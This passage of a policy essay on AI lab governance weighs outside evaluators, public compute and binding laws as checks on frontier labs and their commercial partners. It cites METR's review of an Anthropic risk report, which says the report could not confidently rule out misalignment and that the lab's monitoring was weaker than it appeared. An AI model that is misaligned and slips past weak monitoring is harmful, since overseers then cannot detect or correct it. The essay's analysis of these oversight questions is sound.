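These arrangements help with the information problem that Aghion and Tirole described. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October, shows how an outside reviewer can help. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material that was not in the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

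A trustee who read that review would be better prepared to question executives. But the evaluators cannot stop a release, and the published descriptions of their work cover models and safeguards, not contracts with Amazon or Microsoft. A board could still be misled about how a partner would react to a delay. Evaluators could help prevent this if a lab let them read its partner contracts. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators regardless of what other labs do.

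**Public compute.** A government could build data centres and rent them to labs on terms that did not penalise safety delays. This would be the most direct way to improve a lab's alternatives to its partners, because it would supply the resource they control. But existing programmes are far too small. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024 for academics and other researchers, and it relies partly on computing donated by companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. A public system that could replace even one of Anthropic's partners would cost many billions of dollars, and the government would then have a supplier's power over the lab.

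**Binding laws.** Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little, because rivals without guardians will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. A law holding every lab to the same standard would reduce this problem. It would also protect a lab from a partner's displeasure, since no partner could reasonably blame the lab for a delay the law required.

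California took a step in this direction with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025). The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in roughly that much revenue every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons. The act therefore makes it harder for a lab to secretly ignore its own rules, but the lab still decides how strict they are.

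A stricter law could let a regulator block a release even if the lab or its partners objected. This would help only if the regulator had enough expertise and wanted to use its power for safety. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its models than the US government did.
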